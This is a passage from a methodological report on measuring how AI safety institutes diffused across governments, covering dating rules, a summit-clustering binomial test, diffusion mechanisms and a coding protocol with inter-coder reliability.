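Announcement dates make it hard to argue that institutes spread through learning. *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) defines learning as being influenced by the consequences of a policy elsewhere. The first substantial evaluation results that Araujo and colleagues could cite were in a British update of 20 May 2024. The United States, Japan, the EU and Canada had announced their bodies by then, and Singapore did so two days later. Unless the British shared results privately, the first four could not have learned from them before announcing.

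They could have learned about other things, though. Maggetti and Gilardi also count success in putting a policy into practice and in winning political support. The British taskforce had published a progress report in September 2023 and had recruited well-known researchers, so other governments could see that a public body could attract such people. They could learn how to set up an institute from the start, but not yet whether its tests were useful.

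Competition is also consistent with the early dates. The Centre for Future Generations wrote in 2024 that each country's desire to shape international AI governance had led to "positive competitive dynamics" and so to more institutes, but it did not test this claim. It also reported, from conversations with AI companies, that some had chosen to work with the British institute because its work was the best, not because it was first. If other companies chose on the same basis, governments had less reason to set up an institute quickly.

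An operational date combines the time a government took to decide on an institute with the time it took to set one up. The American institute had a director 93 days after its announcement, and the EU AI Office had its leadership 126 days after the founding decision. India announced its institute in January 2025 and still has no documented start. If a researcher finds that richer countries or those with suitable agencies have earlier operational dates, this may explain only how quickly they hired people, and it would reveal little about why they wanted an institute.

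Functional equivalence can reverse which country counts as the leader and which as the follower. Under the strict test used earlier, which requires a public body to have tested an advanced model, Britain comes first. A looser test that accepts research on verifying AI systems puts Singapore's Digital Trust Centre first, in June 2022. The Centre for Future Generations traces Singapore's approach to a model developed in 2019. In a standard model, either date would make Singapore a possible influence on Britain.

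But Araujo and colleagues describe the influence as running the other way, with Singapore repurposing an existing body to focus more on safety and evaluations "in the model of first-wave AISIs". Both accounts can be correct, since Singapore may have started related work first and later reorganised it along British lines, but a single adoption date can record only one of those events.

### Do adoptions bunch around summits?

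The claim that announcements bunch around summits is one of the few that a simple calculation can check. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the dates in the previous section, with the day added for India.

The test uses the four leaders' summits, which opened in Bletchley on 1 November 2023, Seoul on 21 May 2024, Paris on 10 February 2025, and New Delhi in February 2026. Each gets a 30-day window, from 15 days before the opening day to 14 days after it. The study period runs from 1 June 2023, early enough to include Britain's operational date, to 30 November 2026. The windows cover 120 of its 1,279 days, so their share of the period, *q*, is 0.094.

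Suppose that *n* countries adopt independently and that each is equally likely to do so on any day. On average, *nq* of them will fall inside the windows. The probability that at least *k* do so is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to *n*, of

C(*n*, *i*) × *q*^*i* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* countries from *n*.

Of the eleven announcements, the expected number inside, *nq*, is 11 × 0.094, or about one, but five fall inside. Britain and the United States announced around Bletchley, South Korea and Singapore around Seoul, and India on 30 January 2025, eleven days before the Paris summit. The probability of exactly five is 462 × 0.0938⁵ × 0.9062⁶, or 0.0019. Adding the probabilities of six to eleven gives a probability of 0.0021 for five or more, or about one in 480.

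Only Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU and France have an exact operational date. One of these dates, the EU AI Office's on 29 May 2024, falls inside a window, and chance alone would put at least one there 39% of the time. So the announcements look tied to summits, but the operational dates do not. The table shows how well this contrast holds under other reasonable choices.

| Version of the test | Dates | Inside | Expected | Probability of at least that many |
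|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 11 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Announcement, leaving out Britain and South Korea as hosts | 9 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.045 |
| Announcement, with 60-day windows | 11 | 5 | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| Announcement, 17 October 2023 to 4 June 2024 only | 7 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| Operational start | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Operational start, dating Britain from 2 November 2023 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

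Britain and South Korea each announced an institute around a summit it was hosting. A host has an obvious reason to make announcements at its own event, and the result is much weaker without these two countries. The 60-day windows cover twice the share of days but include no more announcements.

The fourth row deals with a more serious problem, which is that seven of the eleven announcements and two of the four summits came in the first eight months. If interest in AI safety was high in that period, announcements would often fall near a summit even if the summits had no effect. Within those eight months, four of the seven announcements fall inside the windows, and at least that many would do so by chance about 8% of the time.

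Moving a single date also makes a large difference. With four announcements inside the windows instead of five, the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.015, and with three it is 0.077. Redating France could instead raise the count to six and lower the probability to 0.0002, in either of two ways. The main test counts France's evaluation centre as outside the windows, but the only evidence is that the centre existed by July 2024, so the announcement could have come around the Seoul summit. Dating France from its later coalition, INESIA, which the government created on 31 January 2025, would put it in the Paris window.

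The operational result is even less certain, because four of the nine dates are missing. If all four fell inside the windows, the count would be five of nine, with a probability below 0.001. Some secondary accounts say the Canadian and South Korean institutes opened in November 2024, the month the Network first met in San Francisco. If that is right, and if the meeting counts as a fifth summit, three of seven operational dates probably fall inside a window. The probability is then 0.04, and the contrast with announcements largely disappears.

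Singapore's operational date would add to this bunching because of when the evidence was published. The evidence that its institute was working by 20 November 2024 comes from a fact sheet that NIST released for the San Francisco meeting. Officials publish more around summits, so dating adoptions by the first public evidence will make them bunch there even if the work began at other times.

### Why independence fails

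The binomial calculation assumes that each government's timing is independent of the others'. Anthropologists and political scientists call the problem of cases that may have influenced one another Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. He objected that societies with similar customs might have copied them from one another and so could not count as separate evidence. Braun and Gilardi (2006) note in *Taking ‘Galton’s Problem’ Seriously* that researchers use "policy diffusion" to mean interdependent choices, so a diffusion study expects to reject the assumption of independence.

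The calculation can go badly wrong, as it does for the Network. The dates for its founding members fall outside all four windows, which would suggest that membership had nothing to do with summits. Adding a window for the San Francisco meeting brings the total to 150 days, or 11.7% of the period, and puts all ten members inside. The formula then gives a probability of 0.117¹⁰, or about one in two billion. That number is meaningless because the formula treats the ten dates as independent, when they all record the same event. The announcements around Bletchley and Seoul have the same problem to a lesser degree.

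A low probability in this test shows only that the announcements were not both independent and evenly spread over time. Governments may have responded separately to the same pressure, which Maggetti and Gilardi compare to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain, or ministers may have copied one another at a summit. The dates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A summit may also affect only the timing of the announcement. Sunak revealed the British plan six days before his own summit opened, and he probably didn't decide on it that week. If other governments had decided earlier and waited for a good occasion, the summits explain the day of the announcement but not the decision. Anyone running the test now also knows roughly where the dates fall, so they can't choose the width of the windows blind.

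### Membership as both outcome and cause

Diffusion researchers often use membership of the same organisation as an explanatory variable, and the Network is an obvious candidate. Officials meet there, compare methods and see which countries have a working institute, so a researcher might reasonably ask whether joining makes a country more likely to adopt one.

If joining the Network counts as adopting, it makes no sense to ask whether membership leads to adoption. In November 2024, all ten adopters would be members and none of the other 19 Bletchley signatories would be. Membership would predict adoption perfectly, and a logistic regression could not produce a usable estimate, because a larger coefficient would always fit slightly better. Using membership from the previous month does not help. That variable would be zero in every row, because no country was a member in October 2024 and the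 ten left the risk set when they joined.

The researcher has to date adoption by some other event. Using the announcement makes the question meaningful, but there is very little evidence to answer it. Eight of the ten members had announced a body before the Network first met, so formal membership cannot have caused those announcements. Of the 21 signatories that had not yet announced one, only Australia and Kenya were members. By November 2026, Australia had announced a body and Kenya had not. Two of the 19 non-members, India and Germany, had also announced one by then.

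| Status when the Network first met | Not yet announced | Announced by November 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Non-members | 19 | 2 | 10.5% |

The rate among members is almost five times as high, but only because of one country, Australia. If the three later announcements were spread at random among the 21 signatories, at least one would have come from a member 27% of the time. Australia had signed the Seoul Statement six months before the first meeting, so the interest that led it to join may also have led it to found an institute.

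Maggetti and Gilardi's definition of diffusion raises another objection to membership dates. They leave coercion out of their list of mechanisms because they take diffusion to mean spread that no central actor coordinates. Matthews and Boehmke include it. Under the narrower definition, ten governments that join a group on the day its organisers chose do not count as a case of diffusion.

### One measure, several mechanisms

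Even with perfect dates, the researcher would still have to name the mechanism, which is the fourth step. Maggetti and Gilardi examined how researchers had done this in 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012. Some articles studied more than one mechanism, which gave 152 observations, of which 31 had no specified mechanism. The table breaks down the other 121 by mechanism and by the indicators researchers used to measure it.

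| Indicator | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar position or outlook | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Geographic proximity | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Joint membership | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Success of the policy | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of previous adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Only 18 of the 47 entries for learning use the policy's success as an indicator, the only one that Maggetti and Gilardi link directly to learning. Joint membership appears twice as often for emulation as for learning. A researcher who found that governments with more ties to existing institutes adopted sooner could therefore cite published precedents for calling the result either learning or emulation.

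Maggetti and Gilardi then looked for combinations of indicators and research designs that reliably went with each mechanism. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies sets of conditions that occur together with an outcome. They found six combinations for learning, six for emulation and four for competition. These combinations accounted for 41%, 33% and 19% of the cases respectively, so most studies fitted no consistent pattern.

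One research assistant did the coding, so the results could have depended on that person's judgment. According to Maggetti and Gilardi's online appendix, a second analyst recoded a random sample of 15 observations, and agreement was 0.895 on a scale where 0.8 is very reliable. The check covered only the choice of mechanism, which Maggetti and Gilardi considered the part most open to judgment.

The sample ends in 2012 and excludes most articles with fewer than ten citations, so current practice may be better. Within the sample, though, articles published after 2008 measured learning and competition only somewhat more consistently than earlier ones, and emulation no more consistently.

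They advise measuring one mechanism well instead of several badly. For AI safety institutes, learning is probably the best one to measure, since a researcher could record what each institute had published and when, then check whether governments acted after seeing it. The researcher would need operational or functional dates for the institutes that others might learn from and announcement dates for the governments that might learn from them, so a dataset with a single date for each country would not be enough. Elkins and colleagues mixed dates in a similar way in their study of investment treaties.

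### Studying a spread that has not finished

Eleven announcements may be only the beginning of the spread, or nearly all of it. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) tested how much a study's results depend on how far a policy has spread. They took 83 policies that at least 42 American states had adopted and ran a model using only the early adoptions of each, then added the later adoptions year by year and ran the same model each time.

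State lotteries are an example of how this worked. The first model covered 1964 to 1973, by the end of which five states had adopted a lottery. The second added 1974, when Maine became the sixth. Later models extended the period in the same way until 2013, by which time 44 states had lotteries. Each model included the share of a state's neighbours that had already adopted a lottery, a measure of how close the state was in ideology to earlier adopters, and characteristics of the state itself, such as income, population and divided government.

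The estimated effect of neighbours varied substantially in models with fewer than about 20 adoptions, and for five policies it began with absurdly large negative values. With more adoptions, the estimate usually stabilised, but its statistical significance often did not. Mallinson and Jansa had expected significance to become more stable too, and they call this expectation "completely wrong".

Neighbours had a significant effect in at least one model for only 22 of the 83 policies. The effect appeared in the second model for both lotteries and tougher shoplifting penalties, but it lasted only for lotteries. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during criminal proceedings, it was absent with 30 adopters, then appeared, was absent again with 40 and returned by 48. The effect of ideology was also erratic. For anti-hazing laws, it was significant only when the model included 16 to 19 adopters.

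These results do not transfer directly to AI safety institutes. The 83 policies all spread to most states, whereas institutes may not spread much further. The models also left out the variables a specialist would add for each policy, and Mallinson and Jansa warn readers not to treat the estimates as findings about any individual policy. But the problem they identify is likely to be worse for institutes, which have fewer adopters and vary more in form than American state laws.

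Under every dating rule, there have been fewer than 20 adoptions of institutes. At the recent pace of one announcement every seven or eight months, reaching 20 would take more than five years. Mallinson and Jansa do not propose 20 as a minimum, and they say they have reviewed studies with only eight to twelve adoptions. They recommend studying AI policy throughout its development because it is important in itself, provided that researchers present early results as results about early adopters.

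This would change how a researcher reports the role of summits. In the research that Mallinson and Jansa draw on, early adopters tend to have good outside connections and resources to spare, while later ones respond more to a sense that the policy has become normal. A finding that summits mattered in 2023 and 2024 would describe the early adopters. Germany's decision in June 2026, nearly four months after the latest summit, may already belong to a different stage.

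### Countries that have not adopted, and tied dates

Eighteen of the 29 Bletchley signatories have not announced an institute that meets the rule. Event history models can include these countries, but usually treat them as not having adopted one *yet*. Some may never adopt one. For example, the EU AI Office already covers Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, which are all among the 18.

Cure models allow for this by estimating the probability that a country will never adopt. Medical researchers developed them for patients who will never relapse. Mallinson and Jansa consider them most useful once adoptions have clearly levelled off. A cure model used too early can rule out a country that later adopts. In 2025 it might well have ruled out Germany, which had signed the Seoul Statement but had neither joined the Network nor announced an institute.

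Tied dates also remove information, because a test of who followed whom requires the order of adoption within each pair of countries. Eleven adopters form 55 pairs. If the data record only the year of announcement, three countries tie in 2023, five in 2024 and two in 2025, which leaves 41 pairs in a known order. Japan, for example, appears to have announced at the same time as Britain, although it did so more than a month later.

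Using exact dates recovers nearly all of these pairs, but it can also make influence between countries look more likely than it is. The American announcement came six days after the British one, which is hardly enough time for a government to notice a plan, study it and design its own. The two governments were also preparing for the same summit. A researcher can deal with this by requiring a minimum gap, such as three months, before counting one adoption as a possible influence on another.

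If adoption is dated by membership, all ten adopters have the same date, so none of the 45 pairs they form can be put in order. An event history model then reduces to a single comparison between the ten countries that joined and the 19 signatories that did not. This comparison could show that members were richer or had larger AI industries, but not that any of them followed another.

### What documents can show

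Researchers do not have to rely on dates. If a government's papers discuss the British institute before the decision to found its own, that is better evidence of influence than any gap between the two institutes' dates. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, argues that qualitative methods can address both whether one government influenced another and by what mechanism.

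Researchers who study other institutions already use documents in this way. Matthews and Boehmke describe a 2024 study that used citations between state supreme courts to test whether the courts were learning from or imitating one another. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) traces citations in the AI guidance that American states have written for their schools, to see whether the states learn from one another or draw on the same outside sources. Shared sources matter for AI safety institutes too, because two governments could both have followed the Seoul Statement without looking at each other.

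Some evidence suggests that institutes spread through British influence. Araujo and colleagues describe that influence on the first wave, and *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) credits the United Kingdom with creating a new institutional model. Both are outside observers' judgments and may rest partly on the order of the adoption dates. The evidence for Germany is stronger because the minister responsible, Karsten Wildberger, himself named the British institute as a model.

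Similar wording is weaker evidence than a direct reference. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), which discusses public registers of the AI systems that governments use, notes that registers may resemble one another because governments copied them. But the resemblance may also come from similar administrative problems, widely shared norms or a limited vocabulary for describing AI. Likewise, two institutes that both promise to "evaluate frontier models" may just be using the standard term.

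A direct reference can also mislead. Ministers like to cite a respected foreign example to support something they have already decided to do, and they may not mention one they copied from a rival. Researchers should therefore give more weight to documents written before the decision than to speeches made afterwards. Internal briefings are especially useful, and researchers can sometimes get them, as with the Australian one released under freedom of information.

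Researchers can also use documents to help separate the mechanisms, if they decide in advance what would count as evidence for each. An assessment of what the British institute had found, what it cost or how it recruited staff would point to learning. Emulation would be more likely if officials argued that a responsible government should have an institute because its allies did. Worries that AI companies or researchers would go elsewhere would suggest competition. Officials who cited only a summit deadline would be responding to a shared event. If an official cited all four reasons, the researcher would have to judge which came first.

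Eleven cases are too few for most statistical models, but one researcher could read the founding documents of all eleven. The Bennett School's *The politics of AI governance* describes a current Cambridge project on how AI policies spread between countries and how the features of both policies and countries affect this, but it gives no results yet. Germany and Japan would be useful to compare. Japan announced its institute about a month after Bletchley, when it could have known the British plan but hardly any results. Germany decided after Britain had been publishing tests for more than two years, so its government could have learned from them, and its internal papers should show whether officials consulted them.

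## What would a usable codebook say?

Two researchers could read the same founding documents for all eleven adopters and still produce different datasets. A codebook reduces that risk by stating in advance what counts as evidence for each entry. Researchers in American public health have refined the method over about fifty years. They call it policy surveillance, which Burris et al. (2016) define as the ongoing, scientific collection and analysis of laws that matter for health.

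Presley, Reinstein and colleagues (2015), in *Creating Legal Data for Public Health Monitoring and Evaluation*, asked 15 experts to score proposed standards from one to five over two rounds, and the panel accepted 28. Two of the highest-scoring standards, at 4.6 each, require every dataset to have a codebook, which lists the variables and their possible values, and a protocol, which records search terms, sources and reasons for including a law. The experts disagreed about how often to update a dataset, with answers ranging from whenever a new law takes effect to once a year. Some also worried about the cost of having two people do the same work.

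Researchers often do not meet these standards. Schmit, Burris and colleagues complain in *A Call for Formal Reporting Standards for Legal Research* that studies of health laws do not report clearly how they turned legal texts into variables. In March 2025, a group of researchers registered a project to write a reporting standard.

### Why record every date

The best evidence for recording several dates comes from research on prescription drug monitoring programs, the state databases that let American doctors check which controlled drugs a patient has received. Horwitz, Davis and colleagues (2021) recorded when each state enacted its law, when its database became operational, and when doctors had to consult it before prescribing. They linked these dates to insurance claims from a 40% sample of people on Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people. The estimated effect on opioid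 prescriptions depended on which date they used and whose list it came from. They think these choices may explain why earlier studies contradicted one another.

Horwitz and colleagues measured the effects of laws. Dating errors could distort the results of a diffusion study more, because each date enters the model twice, once as a country's own adoption and again as a possible influence on other countries.

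*Policy Surveillance 101*, by the legal research blogger crankylibrarian, distinguishes the dates when a government passes a law, when the law takes effect, when officials can start carrying it out and when it ends. Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research generally recommends using the effective date. The blogger accepts this as long as passing a law has little effect as a signal. That condition fails for AI safety institutes, because other governments may react to the announcement itself. The blogger also advises coders to record as many dates as possible while they have the document open, because going back for them later takes far longer.

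### The decision tree

The coder takes each candidate body through four questions.

1. Is the body part of a government, or has a government given it its role in a public act? If neither, enter it as self-declared and stop.
2. Does an official document give it a task concerning the safety or security risks of advanced AI? The document passes if it mentions frontier, foundation or general-purpose models, names such a model, or gives the body the role of an AI safety institute. If no document does, stop.
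3. Does the body have a head in post, staff recruited for it, or technical work in its own name? If not, keep it in the dataset as "promised" and leave the operational date open.
4. Is it a unit in a ministry, a hosted institute, a designated body or a consortium? A designated body also has to show a changed mandate and at least one other sign of change within a year. Otherwise enter it as "title only".

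The second question lists acceptable wording so that coders don't argue about what "advanced" means. In an example from mental health law, the Center for Public Health Law Research likewise teaches coders to ask how long a first period of compulsory outpatient treatment lasts, not whether it is long. For institutes, a codebook should ask whether the institute has published a test of a named model rather than whether it is technically strong.

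Each question also needs "unknown" as a possible answer. *Laws for health and care worker protection and rights* covers 182 of the World Health Organization's 194 member states. It leaves the other 12 without data because neither their legal texts nor official reports could be obtained. Coding them as having no protection would have been a claim without evidence.

A coder should not discard bodies that don't qualify as institutes. For example, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is public, but no document found so far gives it the role that the second question requires, so it is not coded as an institute. Its model tests still count towards the EU's date for functional equivalence, because that date covers the whole jurisdiction.

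### Which source to believe

When documents disagree, the coder needs an order of preference:

1. The text of the law, decree, decision or founding paper.
2. A dated official statement, such as a press release, a speech transcript or a membership list.
3. An undated official web page, or an official document that describes the event long afterwards.
4. A research report that names its sources.
5. A press report.

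The Center for Public Health Law Research (2024) is stricter. It considers press releases and news accounts no better for measuring law than for measuring vaccination rates, partly because they often omit the date a law takes effect. This is right for legal creation, but it would be wrong for announcements, where the speech or press release is the event, so the second level ranks first in that column. For functional equivalence, the best source is the published test.

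If two sources conflict, the coder follows the higher-ranked one. Between sources of the same rank, the coder prefers the one written closer to the event and, if that doesn't resolve the conflict, enters an interval that covers both dates. Several newspapers that ran the same news agency story count as one source. The phrase "will establish" shows that a body did not yet exist when the source was written, while "established" gives only the latest date it could have begun.

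Exceptions are fine as long as the coder writes them down. ASTHO's *Research Protocol for Public Health Infrastructure Legislation* (2024), from an association of American state health officials, generally uses the day the governor signed a bill. If the legislature's website reports an earlier signing, the protocol uses the date of that website entry. But it calls either date the "effective date", which could mislead anyone who downloaded the data without reading the rule.

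Governments also edit and remove pages. The coder should save a copy of every document on the day they read it and note when it was published and last changed. If the page later changes, the coder keeps both versions and dates the event from the earliest one that reports it. A saved copy of a deleted page ranks as high as the original page did. If nobody saved a copy, the coder has to rely on a source that quoted the page, which ranks lower.

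Later compilations can also leave out the earliest records. crankylibrarian found that an online legal database's history of one Delaware regulation omitted the original 2016 version, which was still in the state's own register. NIST's use of the American institute's current name for past events can mislead readers in a similar way.

*Global Legal Environment for LGBTQ+ Sexuality and Public Health* describes a good model for coding documents in other languages. Its researchers used two coders, with a native speaker as the main coder for most texts, and posted online every law they cited. A Japanese speaker could probably settle in minutes whether Japan's institute had added "research" to its job or whether only the translation had changed.

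### India through the whole tree

India's institute is a useful test because some lists count it and others don't. It passes the first question because the government announced it and placed its hub in the IndiaAI Mission, and the second because the government named it an AI safety institute. On the third, a government magazine reported in March 2026 that work on tools and frameworks had begun, but no document found so far names a head, recruited staff or a technical publication. The answer is therefore "unknown", and India stays in the dataset as "promised". On the fourth question, it is a consortium.

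The table shows the columns that each row of the dataset needs, with India's entries as of November 2026.

| Column | What the coder enters | India |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Earliest and latest possible day | 30 January 2025 |
| Legal creation | The same, for the day the act took effect | 30 January 2025 to 31 March 2026 |
| Operational start | The same, with the sign that fixed the date | Unknown |
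| Functional equivalence | The same, for any public body in the jurisdiction | Unknown |
| Membership | Day of first listing, or "not a member" and the date of the list | Not a member, July 2026 |
| Precision | Day, month or interval, for each date | Day for announcement, interval for legal creation |
| Source | Title, level, publication date and saved copy, for each date | Official statements, level 2 |
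| Form | The answer to question 4 | Consortium |
| Renaming or exit | Date, type of change and result of the continuity test | None found |
| Last evaluation | Date of the latest published test | None found |

A second coder might also enter 30 January 2025 as the date India's institute was legally created. To prevent this, the codebook should say that an announcement counts as a founding act only if it reports a decision the government has already made, as Germany's did in June 2026. For India, the coder knows only that the institute was announced in January 2025 and that official sources described it as established by March 2026. The coder should record that interval rather than its midpoint in late August 2025, because there is no evidence for that date. Any count for December 2025 would then include India only in its upper figure.

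The dataset should have one row for each version of a body. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Module 5* tells coders who track laws over time to recode a law whenever it changes. The American institute would have three rows, one for each name, linked by a permanent ID. A researcher who thinks dropping "safety" from the name ended the adoption can stop at the first row, and one who accepts the continuity test can join all three.

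### Do two coders agree?

A codebook is repeatable only if a second person gets similar answers from it. The simplest measure is the share of bodies on which two coders agree, but they would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 20 invented bodies is an AI safety institute.

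| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| First coder: no | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 8 + 7 = 15 of the 20 bodies, so observed agreement is 0.75. By chance, both would say yes with probability 11/20 × 10/20 = 0.275 and both would say no with probability 9/20 × 10/20 = 0.225, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

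Whether 0.50 is good enough depends on the scale. It is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's widely used scale, though *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that they described their own guidelines as arbitrary. It is "weak" on McHugh's stricter scale, which *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* presents alongside theirs. The estimate is also imprecise, because with only 20 bodies a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

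Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose the coders agree on one yes and 17 noes, and each says yes to one more body that the other rejects. They now agree on 90% of the 20 bodies, but chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an extreme case in which eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item but a multi-rater kappa of only 0.027.

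Agreement between coders would be hard to interpret in a study of all 193 UN members, because almost every country is an obvious no. Researchers should instead test their coders on the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, and publish the full table of agreements alongside kappa. Kappa is a poor measure for dates because it treats a one-day disagreement the same as a two-year one. The typical gap in days between the two coders' dates is more informative.

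Under Presley and colleagues' procedure, two people code everything until they agree 95% of the time, after which a second person checks 20% of new entries. For 20 bodies, 95% agreement allows one disagreement. The coders above had five disagreements, so they would discuss them, rewrite the unclear rule and recode. There are so few institutes that it makes sense to keep having two people code every one.

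### Matching the date to the question

Maggetti and Gilardi recommend checking whether any indicator omits something essential and whether it includes something that doesn't belong, two checks they take from earlier work on measurement. Judged by these checks, none of the five dating rules suits every study.

Researchers studying agenda-setting want to know when governments began to treat advanced AI as a problem that needed its own institution. The announcement date fits best, because the operational date comes after months of recruitment. Even the announcement may come late, since *Policy Diffusion* points out that policies also spread while people are still defining the problem. Parliamentary debates and internal briefings could show when a government began defining it.

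For studies of state capacity, the operational date is better than the announcement date, since a government can announce an institute before it has any staff. But appointing one director is enough to set the operational date, so these studies should also use the dates of the first and latest tests.

Membership suits research on international cooperation, but it misses cooperation outside the Network, such as Germany's joint statements with Britain and France. The researcher should therefore also record joint tests and agreements between pairs of countries. Legal creation suits research on how domestic law and politics shape institutes, and functional equivalence suits research on which governments can examine a model at all.

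Gilardi (2016) advises researchers to say whether they want to understand diffusion itself or use it to explain something else. A researcher who asks whether having an institute changed a country's AI laws is using diffusion to explain something else. That study needs the date the institute began operating, because an institute without staff is unlikely to have advised anyone. This holds even if the same researcher used announcements to explain why the institute was founded.

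### One headline rule or several

A single headline rule makes studies comparable and limits the temptation to choose the date that gives the most interesting result. Five dating rules combined with six ways of treating contested bodies would give 30 versions of the curve, and a researcher who tried them all could probably find one to support almost any theory. But a single rule also hides how much the result depends on the choice of rule. Chicago Policy Review's *Who Assesses the Assessors?*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study by Horwitz and colleagues, suggests publishing several results with their methods and then arguing for one.

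A sensitivity table can do this. The first row gives the headline result, and each later row changes one coding decision. The example below uses announcement as the headline because it is close to the decision a diffusion study tries to explain and has the fewest missing dates. The pace compares the hazard among the Bletchley signatories from December 2023 to May 2024 with their hazard over the following six months. The last column uses the 30-day windows around the four leaders' summits.

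| Rule or change | Adopters, November 2026 | Pace | Dates near a summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement (headline) | 11 | Falls | 5 of 11 |
| Legal creation | 11 | Probably falls | 2 of 5 known |
| Operational start | 9 | Unclear | 1 of 5 known |
| Membership | 10 | Rises | 0 of 10 |
| Functional equivalence | 5 | Rises | Too few known |
| Announcement, without the EU | 10 | Falls | 5 of 10 |
| Announcement, with China's association | 12 | Falls | 6 of 12 |
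| Announcement, with the Seoul Statement as a promise | 12 | Falls | 9 of 12 |

The slowdown remains under every change to the list of bodies but disappears under some changes to the date. The link with summits is strongest under the loosest definition of a promise, but that definition puts six adoptions on the opening day of a summit, which is a reason to distrust the link there.

The researcher should fix the headline rule and the list of rows before running the analysis, and publish every row, including the inconvenient ones. It is too late to fix them fully in advance for adoptions whose dates are already known, but if the codebook is public before the next government founds an institute, nobody can adjust the rule to fit that case.
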